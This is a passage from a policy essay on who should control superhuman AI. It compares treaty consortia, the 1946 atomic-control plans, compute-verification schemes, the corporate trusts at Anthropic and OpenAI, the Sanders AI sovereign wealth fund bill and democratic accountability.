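The allies probably needed these rules less than one would expect from the numbers, since the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The arrangement was also fair in one sense, because every member that paid for the system got a matching share of the votes. But the negotiators based the quotas on long-distance telephone traffic, which mostly reflected wealth. Japan had about half as many people as the United States but only about a thirtieth as many votes. The original founders included no country in Africa or Latin America, and only Japan in Asia.

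Votes based on use would be even less fair for AI. The Intelsat Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) gives the example of a member with a 3% quota whose share rises by one point because it accounts for 4% of the system's use. Under the same rule, countries that already used AI heavily would gain votes, which they could use to give themselves more AI. A country whose workers lost their jobs to foreign AI exports would gain no votes for that harm.

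In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill drafts an "Intelsat for AGI" that has the same problem. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that don't train frontier models without permission, half split equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 0.9%. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%. MacAskill admits that the plan is unjust to most of the world but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to share control at all.

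Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies could own equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. The main check on it would then be the founders' rule, which would require it to get the agreement of five of its eight partners.

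MacAskill proposes other safeguards in addition to voting rules. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders. This is a much better safeguard than a clause in a treaty. But a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so the partners would also have to trust that the hardware in American data centres prevents the US government from making a copy.

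### The plans of 1946

The United States once proposed an agency more powerful than any of these three precedents. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, published a plan for controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal led the consultants who wrote it, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. A country that owned a reactor could switch from making electricity to making bombs, and inspectors would have to prove what it intended. They therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. A national government that opened its own uranium mine would clearly be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority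 would also spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have plants on their own territory and roughly a year's warning before the first bomb.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June, made it tougher. He wanted violators to be punished swiftly and with certainty, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

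The Soviet Union made the opposite proposal five days later. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, which were all American, and discuss controls afterwards. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto. He had reason to, because the Soviet Union could count on only one ally, Poland, in the twelve-member commission debating the American plan. In December the commission approved it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

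Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. Either the Soviet Union would have to reveal its mines and factories while the United States kept its bombs, or the United States would have to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union had any. No treaty wording could have removed this problem completely, and it may not have been decisive. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Acheson had disliked Baruch's talk of punishment because the only way to punish a great power for breaking a treaty is to go to war with it.

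An AI treaty would face the same argument over who goes first, with the United States ahead again. China would probably not open its data centres to inspectors while American companies kept more capable models, and the United States would probably not delete those models in exchange for a promise of inspections. A freeze that started everywhere on the same day would help, but it would preserve the American lead. Deleting models is harder to verify than destroying bombs, because an inspector can watch someone erase a file but cannot be sure that no copy exists.

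When the IAEA opened in 1957, it was much closer to the kind of inspectorate that Acheson's consultants had rejected. It has still proved useful, which offers some hope for controlling AI if governments would accept an international inspectorate but never an international owner.

### What an agency could check

Models are easy to copy, so an inspectorate would focus on the equipment that trains them, which is hard to hide. Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of chips of the 2024 standard and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. This equipment is also easier to trace than nuclear equipment. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each kind of nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

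A large training run is hard to hide because it needs many chips running for months. MacAskill's consortium would have to approve any run of more than 10²⁷ computing operations. A chip that did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 79,000 years to do that many. A developer with 100,000 of these chips would need over nine months, during which an agency could look for the building, the power supply and the heat.

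The agency could also check what the chips it knew about were doing. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that takes too long to answer may be busy with a secret training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. Suppose a company is secretly using 5% of its chips. If an auditor tests 50 chips, the chance of picking at least one of the secretly used ones is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the company is using only 1%, the chance falls to 39%, and the auditor needs a larger sample. Chips are also busy when they answer customers' questions, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

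Sampling works only for chips that the auditor knows about. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large undeclared weapons programme. The agency later obtained broader powers to visit undeclared sites, but only in states that accept those powers. An AI agency would need to register advanced chips from the day they left the factory, and many chips would already be in private hands when it started.

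Better training methods could make even a perfect register ineffective. If they halved the computing power needed each year, after five years a developer could train the same model in the same time with about 3,000 chips instead of 100,000. MacAskill thinks American leaders could come to believe that AI might improve efficiency by a factor of 100,000 within a year, which would reduce the number of chips needed to one. The agency could keep lowering its threshold, but it would soon be monitoring universities and ordinary businesses. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would make much less sense if algorithms improved a great deal or developers could spread a training run over many small sites.

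An agency could not find every copy of a model, because even one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. It also could not erase researchers' knowledge of a new training method. A model's electricity use would not reveal its goals, so the agency would have to examine the model directly. Any overseer would find this difficult if the system understood more than its examiners did, and the owner would worry that inspectors were stealing its secrets.

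Verification would therefore be a good way to confirm that nobody was carrying out a huge new training run, but a poor way to confirm that an existing superhuman AI was safe or that no one had copied it. An agreement would be most useful if it took effect before anyone had such a system.

### The case for a multinational agency

The main argument for an agency is that it could end the race. An inspectorate would let each developer or government slow down and check that its rivals had done the same, while an agency with a monopoly would have no rivals. MacAskill thinks that even being able to pause for a few months while AI was improving rapidly could be hugely valuable.

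Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They favour using it, but argue that people who don't yet want a halt should also want the ability to order one. They rate the risks of losing control, misuse and war as low in a world with an Off Switch and an eventual halt. They rate no other scenario low on more than one of these risks. But these ratings apply only if the plan works, and they describe it as difficult to implement.

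Without an agreement, governments might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable, because each side's security would have to keep out terrorists yet be weak enough for rival governments to see in. Official inspectors would give those governments the same information with less risk of war.

The agency would also represent more of the people whom AI affects, though how many depends on its design. Nearly every country belongs to the IAEA, but only 35 sit on its board at a time. MacAskill's consortium would give nine governments a real say, offer many others a share of the profits, and promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. This falls short of equal treatment, but it is more than a foreign country would get from a company or a purely American project.

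### Objections and replies

Intelsat's history is mixed evidence on whether diplomacy is fast enough if superhuman AI is only a few years away. The United States and its allies signed the interim agreement two years after Congress passed the Satellite Act, and launched the first satellite eight months later. They did this by starting with a small group and postponing the hardest questions. Negotiators began work on the permanent agreement in February 1969 and settled the text in May 1971, but it did not take effect until 1973. Even two years may be too long for AI, and an AI agreement could take longer, because the American negotiators of Intelsat were in a hurry to sign and had little to fear from sharing commercial satellites.

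An agency would also have to make decisions quickly once it existed. If each founding government could use the kill switches without asking the others, the agency could stop dangerous models quickly even if it approved new ones slowly. This would lead to more needless shutdowns, since a false alarm by any one of the nine founders would be enough to cause one.

Another objection is that the agency would have to either exclude China, which wouldn't end the most important race, or give an authoritarian government a share in the most powerful technology in the world. MacAskill would start with democracies and encourage China to join later without a founder's powers. The Chinese government would probably expect to be outvoted, as Gromyko did under the Baruch Plan. The dilemma is much less serious for an inspectorate, because a member can admit inspectors without receiving anyone else's model.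 The IAEA's board, for example, includes both democracies and dictatorships.

MacAskill also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become tyrannical than a single democracy, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators, and the median leader in a group is especially unlikely to. Suppose each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting to abuse the AI. The chance that at least five did would be about 0.09%. But this assumes each leader has one vote, and under his own scheme the American president would control 52% of the votes. On ordinary decisions, the chance of a majority for abuse would therefore be at least 10%. His argument supports equal votes, or at least a long list of major decisions that the president could not make alone.

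Members could also break the agreement or leave it. Any government could leave the 1964 Intelsat treaty on three months' notice. In 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. A country that left an AI agency would keep everything its researchers had learned. The other members could refuse to sell it chips and exclude it from trade in AI, as MacAskill proposes. They could also use the kill switches on any shared data centre in its territory. Those penalties might deter most countries, but they would work less well against the United States, which would have half the computing power, or a country that had already hidden enough chips.

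The superpowers might be able to cheat without leaving the agency. While Intelsat flourished, national armed forces ran their own secret satellites outside it. Military uses matter far more for AI, and a member could insist on a similar exception. If the agency agreed, it would control civilian AI but leave the most dangerous systems to national governments.

The most serious objection is that voters could not remove the people who run the agency. Citizens can vote out their national government, and the new government might appoint a different delegate to the board that chooses the agency's managers, but the other delegates could outvote that one. Few voters would choose a government for that reason. CERN and the IAEA are no more accountable to voters, but that is less dangerous because neither has the means to take over the world.

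One reply is to make the treaty temporary. Intelsat's founders promised to renegotiate, and in 1973 they capped the American vote at 40% and made room for regional competitors. Intelsat became a private company in 2001 because other satellites and cables had made it less important. MacAskill would require a permanent agreement for his consortium within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But when the United States promised to renegotiate, both sides expected its lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen the allies' position at the second negotiation. With superhuman AI, the leader's advantage might grow every year, and by the second negotiation the leader might have no reason to make concessions.

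Barnett and Scher see a medium risk of locking in something harmful even in the scenario they prefer. A body with enough power to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI could also favour its friends. An inspectorate is safer in this respect than a laboratory or a consortium, because its leaders would have no superhuman AI to help them resist dismissal and governments could stop funding it. The more an agency does to end the race, by owning the only project and banning all others, the harder the agency will be to reverse.

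### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have so far created forums for discussing AI, but no agency that can inspect or stop it. The United States and China began a new round of talks in September 2026. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The two sides planned another exchange by November. Such talks let each government ask about the other's AI, but do not let it verify the answers.

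The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, and the panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) the following July. The panel assesses AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks so that governments can argue from the same evidence. Its members come from countries as different as the United States, China, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, so it represents the world better than any consortium of chip-producing countries would. But it holds none of the six decision rights. The resolution that created the panel also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss the subject but cannot bind one another.

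Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, as the first binding treaty on AI. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they observe that it doesn't specifically address the risk of extinction. They argue that states' duty to protect life under international law already requires them to regulate that risk. Even if a court agreed, it could tell a government to act on superhuman AI without creating an agency to do so. Campaigners for a treaty to prohibit such systems would still need governments to negotiate one.

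In early 2026 the American government left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and declined to sign the second International AI Safety Report after commenting on drafts. If it won't endorse a summary of the evidence, it seems unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to its most valuable data centres. The September talks suggest that it prefers to deal with China directly.

A channel for governments to communicate about AI incidents is still worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

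## Control by a public-interest trust

A public-interest trust is a body whose trustees hold shares or decision rights and have a legal duty to use them for the public or for a stated purpose. A company can create one with some legal work and its shareholders' consent, while a treaty takes years to negotiate. Supporters hope that trustees will think less about profit than a company's owners do, and less about the next election than a government does. Anthropic and OpenAI already have bodies roughly like this, and a bill in Congress would create one for the whole American AI industry.

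### How a trust works

A trust separates managing property from benefiting from it. A settlor gives property to trustees, who become its legal owners but must use it for the beneficiaries. Suppose a woman leaves $1 million in shares to her brother, in trust for her children's education. He can sell the shares and buy others. If he spends the money on a boat for himself, the children can ask a court to make him repay it and to replace him as trustee.

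The brother owes the children a fiduciary duty, which means he must act in their interests and not his own. He may not buy the trust's shares for himself, even at a fair price, unless they or a court agree. Judges are strict about this because beneficiaries often can't see what a trustee is doing.

All of this depends on somebody being able to sue. A trust for humanity has billions of beneficiaries, none of whom owns a definite share. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), an English court faced a smaller version of this problem. A woman had left money to the bishop for "objects of benevolence and liberality" of his choosing. The court refused to uphold the trust because nobody in particular could ask a judge to enforce it.

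The law now addresses this in two ways. If the purpose is charitable, a public official, usually the attorney general, can sue on the public's behalf. Delaware and some other places also allow purpose trusts, which serve a stated aim that need not be charitable, and the trust document can name who may enforce it. A settlor who names these enforcers also decides, in effect, which failures are likely to reach a court.

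Several other arrangements have similar names or aims, but they give different people the right to sue.

| Arrangement | Whose interests come first | Who can sue when the people in charge fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private trust | Named beneficiaries | The beneficiaries |
| Purpose trust | A stated purpose | People whom the trust document names |
| Charity | A charitable purpose | Mainly the attorney general |
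| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, people the company affects and a stated public benefit, in balance | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
| State fund | Whatever the statute lists | Depends on the statute, and often nobody outside government |
| Public trust doctrine | The public, in resources such as navigable waters | Citizens, in many American states |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the three interests in the table. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, Delaware law lets shareholders sue over that balance when together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each when it joined the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so $2 million bought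 about 24,100 of them. The listing therefore let many more investors bring such a lawsuit. People who own no shares cannot bring one, even if they lost a job because of Anthropic's AI.

Under the public trust doctrine, a state holds certain natural resources for its people and cannot simply give them away. In 1892 the US Supreme Court let Illinois take back more than 1,000 acres of Chicago's lakebed that the state legislature had granted to a railway. Courts have applied the doctrine mainly to water and shoreline, and extending it to model weights on a company's computers would be awkward.

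### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a Delaware purpose trust attached. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) states that the company's mission is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The trustees must ensure that Anthropic pursues both this mission and profit, so the company's commercial success is part of their job.

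The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The company chose the first trustees, and trustees have since chosen their own successors. Their power comes from a single Class T share, which pays no dividends but lets them elect four of the seven directors. The trust therefore chooses most of the people who hold the six decision rights, but holds none of those rights itself.

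Suppose the trustees think a finished model is too dangerous to release, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, disagrees. They cannot forbid the release or, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, dismiss him directly. They can ask their four directors to stop the release and replace any who refuse. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of general votes, so it decides the other three seats. If one of the trust's directors sides with the directors in those seats, the release goes ahead by four votes to three, unless the trustees replace that director in time. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast their share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can settle any general vote of shareholders.

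Shareholders can also change the trust itself. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical essay from before the listing, points out that a supermajority could amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Until November 2025, one of the two routes for doing so required 75% of the voting power, excluding some classes of shares (Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026)).

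The essay quotes the law professor John Morley and his colleagues, who call the supermajority rule "a kind of failsafe". An untested institution probably needs one, since trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise go badly wrong and nobody could remove them. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can still overrule the trust together, and they are the people the trustees would most need to restrain. They would have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, including some options, and at the offer price this holding was worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would still leave him about $4 billion.

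Enforcement has the same weakness. According to Morley and his colleagues, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. They mention no such right for the public, although the trust exists for its benefit.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its recent appointments support his view. Anthropic added Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and later the jurist Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom it praised for his background in law, governance and international affairs. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's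 *Who controls powerful AI?* The head of a drug company knows how to stop a promising product that fails its safety tests, but neither member could check a claim about a model's internal workings without expert help.

The Standard also reports that because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuse it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, so a trust meant to check the company's managers has led to the removal of an ordinary check on them.

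By late 2026 no public dispute had shown whether the trustees would act against the founders. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company can afford some delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and received about $79.4 billion from the share sale, against $69.8 billion in purchases and leases due within 12 months. But its total commitments are about $895.4 billion, so even trustees with no shares would know that a long pause might bankrupt the company.

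### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity created a for-profit company to raise money and kept control of the company. Microsoft, the main investor, had no vote on the charity's board.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, offered to hire them. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

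The directors had all the legal power over the company that a trustee would need, but its most valuable asset was its staff, who could all resign. Researchers who left would need a computing cluster, and Microsoft had one ready for them. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman is a poor test of how trustees would fare if they stopped a dangerous model. The lawyers who reviewed the dismissal concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that it acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because it was worried about product safety. Directors who could publish alarming test results might keep more of their staff.

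Superhuman AI would make staff support matter less in this kind of contest. If AI did most of a developer's research, a walkout would do little harm, so a board could dismiss the chief executive without being forced out itself. But a chief executive who controlled the AI could also ignore the board and stay in charge without needing the staff.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended its parent charity's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in those states and could have gone to court to block it. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control, and the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead in October. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130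 billion. It also appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security decisions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Enforcement by outsiders can therefore work. Two officials with no stake in OpenAI got its managers to give up a plan they wanted, without a trial. But the two sides bargained in private, and an attorney general answers to the voters of one state, while OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity.

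Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation holds part of the right to stop, because its safety committee can halt the release of a model. This power would have been little use against the Hugging Face attack, because nobody had proposed to release anything. The Foundation also began with nearly the same directors as the company, so they were largely supervising themselves. The terms of the restructuring required that, by October 2026, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, not sit on the company's board.

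The committee's power was still largely untested in late 2026. OpenAI described its September pause as the company's own decision. If OpenAI dismantled its threshold team, as the Financial Times reported, the committee has lost the people best able to tell it when to act.

The Foundation also has a conflict of interest, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. Its first pledge was $25 billion, for curing diseases and helping society to cope with AI. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion at the 2025 valuation, more than half the pledge. Even directors who weren't greedy might hesitate, because the money would have paid for medical research. Anthropic's trust avoids this conflict because it has no economic stake in the company.

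Foundations do sometimes win these fights. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls about 77% of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk, disagreed with the company's board over how many directors to replace. The chair and six other directors stepped down. But the foundation wanted the company to compete harder, which employees and investors rarely oppose.

### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

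Anthropic and OpenAI largely designed the bodies that supervise them. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), that would create a body the companies would not design. It would be a state fund inside the Treasury, but it would work much like a trust because its commissioners would vote the fund's shares to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

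The bill would require companies to pay a tax in stock. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund. An investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The tax would also apply to later share issues, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out. If the company then sold 20 shares to raise money, it would have to give the fund 20 more. The original owners would hold 100 of 240 shares, or 41.7%, instead of the 45.5% they would have held if the tax had applied only once.

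The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. That covers developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, makers of AI chips, owners of AI data centres and manufacturers of advanced robots. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, which seems far too short for a company like Google.

The bill requires companies to hand over half of every class of stock, and Anthropic has only one Class T share and one Class F share. Read literally, this clause would require Anthropic to issue a second share of each class to the fund. The trust's independent trustees could then no longer elect four directors on their own, and the founders would have to share their 50.1% of the votes.

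With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a shareholder resolution but could not pass one if everybody else voted against it. Many shareholders don't vote, however. If a fifth of the other shares went unvoted, the fund would win by 50 votes to 40. Its representatives on each board could put the five goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. American Action Forum objects that suppliers might then compete for political favour instead of making the best product. This danger is real, but a commissioner who could never overrule investors would add little to public safety.

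The bill also forbids the commission from voting its shares in rival companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals. Enforcing it would create a more serious problem, because a commission that voted to slow training at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together would arguably break the rule. The commission might therefore be unable to end a race between companies even though it owned half of each.

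#### Who would choose the commissioners

The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would provide the lists for four seats, including the chair, and the Speaker of the House would provide the lists for the other three. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms and could not work for an AI company for five years afterwards. All seven terms could begin at about the same time, so one president could fill the whole commission.

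The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But since 2020 the Supreme Court has cut back Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so the courts might strike down that clause. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. Sanders said its decisions would be "accountable to the public", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But the bill gives citizens no right to sue or remove the commissioners, so voters could only elect different politicians and wait for vacancies.

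Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, has proposed a more direct version. His campaign's *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) proposes that the public elect, or public bodies appoint, one more than half of the directors at each frontier company. Voters would know more clearly whom to blame, but directors who had to win elections would lose some of the independence that makes a trust attractive.

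#### What the fund would pay

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). That comes to $350 billion a year, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans.

The arithmetic is right, but it treats the shares' market value as cash. Under the bill, the fund can't be forced to sell shares to make payouts. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are unprofitable. Every share normally receives the same dividend, so to pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay all shareholders a total of $700 billion. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and made an operating loss in the third quarter. If the companies paid dividends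 worth 1% of their value, each American would get about $205. The fund's value would also fall if investors expected the commissioners to put other goals ahead of profit.

The payments could make it harder to stop dangerous AI. If a halt to training cut the fund's value by 20%, a household of four would lose about $800 a year under Sanders' formula. Politicians would hear complaints about the loss immediately, but nobody would see an accident that the halt had prevented. The payments would also go only to Americans, although the bill describes AI as a product of humanity's collective intelligence.

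#### Other plans for public stakes

Many people who would never support Sanders' bill like the idea of a public stake. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a share of the growth from AI, and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. On 5 June President Trump said a government stake could be "a partnership with the American public", according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). He also told reporters he would soon discuss stakes with AI companies. He had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but 16 months later no fund existed.

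These plans deal mainly with the right to allocate the gains. Sanders complained to AP that people like Altman and Trump might "buy off the public" with 5% of profits, while he wanted a say in what the companies do. He is right that dividends alone don't provide one, but a fund that only collected dividends would be much simpler to run and less tempting for a president to capture.

Sanders' bill went to the Senate Finance Committee the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2026) recorded no further action by August. It will lapse in January 2027, when the new Congress meets, unless both houses pass it first.

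### Whether trustees would be freer

A trustee who owns no shares loses nothing personally by delaying a profitable model, and one with a long term in office can make a decision that is unpopular this year. Many countries have made their central banks independent for a similar reason: politicians like to cut interest rates before elections. A trust can also be set up to benefit foreigners, who have no vote in American elections and no share in Sanders' fund.

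Central banks, however, usually have a target that outsiders can measure, such as 2% inflation. Trustees free from the pressures of profit and elections would still have no such measure for the benefit of humanity. Two honest trustees could disagree about whether a model that speeds up medical progress but puts millions out of work is a benefit, and neither could prove the other wrong.

It also makes the choice of trustees more important, and boards that choose their own members tend to choose people like themselves. Choosing their own members prevents a hostile politician from packing the board. But trustees with the same friends and training will probably make the same mistakes, and no outsider will be on the board to notice. Anthropic's trustees have this problem in a mild form, since the company picked the first of them.

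A vague purpose also makes the duty hard to enforce, even for someone with the right to sue. A judge can tell when a trustee has bought a boat with money held for children, but would find it far harder to decide whether releasing a model was in humanity's long-term interest. A court would therefore usually accept any decision that the trustees had made carefully and honestly. This means courts would identify corruption more reliably than timidity, which could easily cause a trust to fail.

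Trustees also depend on the company for information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Anthropic must notify its trust of actions that could significantly alter the company. That is better, but trustees without staff to test a model must still rely on the company's reports and the model's answers.

Finally, the beneficiaries cannot remove the trustees. Under English law, the adult beneficiaries of a private trust can end it if they all agree. All of humanity will never agree, and nobody has asked people whether they consent to the trust. A trust for everyone therefore has a weaker claim to legitimacy than a parliament, even if its trustees mean well, and its errors are harder to reverse. This matters less if the trustees can only refuse a dangerous step. If they could also order a superhuman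 AI to act, they would be a small, unelected government.

### What would make a trust independent

An independent trust would need its own money, held in assets other than shares of the company it oversees. If it needed $200 million a year for staff, computing power and outside tests, a $5 billion endowment with an annual payout of 4% would cover that. The endowment would equal about 6% of the record $81.3 billion that Anthropic's listing raised, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The developer could pay it in full at the start, with no right to withhold or reclaim it.

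The trust's staff should be able to test models during training and before release, without the developer watching. The developer's employees should be able to report concerns directly to the trust's staff. Trustees should work full time, because a person with another demanding job cannot follow a system that changes every month.

No single person or institution should choose most of the trustees. Courts, universities, legislatures and foreign governments could each appoint some, and a few members might be citizens drawn by lot. Long, staggered terms would help keep any one person from filling most of the seats. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14 years, with one term ending every two years, so a president normally fills two seats in a four-year term. Under the Sanders bill, a president could fill all seven. A court should be able to remove a trustee for misconduct, but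 neither the founders nor the president should be able to remove one for refusing their requests.

Someone outside the company also needs the right to sue. Jersey, which has a large trust industry, requires a trust for a non-charitable purpose to have an enforcer, who cannot also be a trustee. A trust over a superhuman AI could have several enforcers, such as an attorney general, a union and a foreign regulator. They would sue over failures a court can recognise, such as trustees approving a model without seeing its test results.

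An order to stop must also take effect even if the staff side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023. A trust that only elects directors might be unable to enforce such an order. It would have more power under a safeguard like MacAskill's, in which the trust and the company would each hold one of the two keys needed to decrypt the model weights. Copies already running would need a separate shutdown mechanism.

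Founders could adopt most of these measures now, but a statute would probably be needed to stop them from repealing the measures and to let outsiders sue. Founders are unlikely to give up the power to repeal, and a contract can't easily give the right to sue to people who haven't signed it.

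## Control by voters and citizens

Instead of relying on trustees they never chose, people could decide for themselves by electing representatives or taking part directly. Control by an elected president is different from control by the people who elected him, though his government may claim they are the same. By September 2026, President Trump had rejected calls to slow AI down, and 67% of American adults in a survey that month disapproved of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Voters control an executive only if they can find out what it has done, judge those actions, and replace it before its decisions become permanent.

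### From voter to developer

Political scientists describe representative government as a chain of delegation. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) traces the chain from voters to legislators, ministers and civil servants. At each link, those who delegate a task keep some power to check the work and dismiss whoever does it badly. For superhuman AI, the chain would run from voters to a legislature, then to an agency, and then to a developer.

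Elections are a crude way to give instructions, because each vote has to cover dozens of issues. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans in November 2026. Even voters who cared most about AI might not have known how to vote, since the Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either major party is better at handling it.

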